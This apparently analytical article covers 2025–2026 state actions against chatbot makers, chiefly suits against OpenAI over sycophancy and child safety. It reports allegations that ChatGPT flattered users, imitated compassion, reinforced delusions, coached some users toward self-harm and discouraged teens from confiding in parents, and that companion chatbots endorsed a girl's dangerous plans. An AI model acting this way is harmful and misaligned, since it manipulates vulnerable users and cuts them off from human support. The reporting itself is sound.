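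That December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies and products about sycophancy and child safety, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (2025). The recipients included the makers of ChatGPT and Claude as well as Chai, Replika and Nomi. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to bring a chatbot harm case when it sued Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government. In June, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user engagement and the treatment of minors, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

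Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. These eight states allege that OpenAI earned users' trust by designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and coached some users to harm themselves or others (summarized in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they tell it. The eight suits are not independent findings, because the states share lawyers and, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, large passages of the complaints are identical.

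The suits treat ChatGPT as both a companion and an assistant. Florida's *Complaint* says ChatGPT imitates empathy to take the place of human relationships as "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner". It identifies sycophancy, memory and first-person language as features that draw users in. But it also accuses OpenAI of falsely advertising ChatGPT as reliable for work, medical questions and money. The advertising claim would fit a companion app poorly, since few people download one for those purposes.

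The states rely mainly on general consumer protection law, so they do not have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion. Florida can argue that the product was unfair or that OpenAI's promises were misleading, whatever kind of chatbot ChatGPT is. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT's human manner deceives people who came for something else. Imitated friendship would play a different part in a case against Replika, because Replika's users know they are paying for simulated affection.

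Some of Florida's evidence does not distinguish between the two kinds of product. The complaint cites Clark's finding that 30% of chatbots supported a teenager's wish to join her AI friends in eternity, but most of those chatbots were companion apps. It also quotes an example from a Stanford article about AI companions, in which a chatbot welcomed a troubled girl's plan to go into the woods. These examples show what chatbots can do, but the ChatGPT transcripts quoted in the complaint better support the state's case about ChatGPT's own design.

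OpenAI says that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it also asks for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". A single rule for both kinds of product would be easy to defend on method assistance or crisis referral, because both have failed in those ways. It would be harder to write one on romance, because the burden would fall mostly on companion apps.
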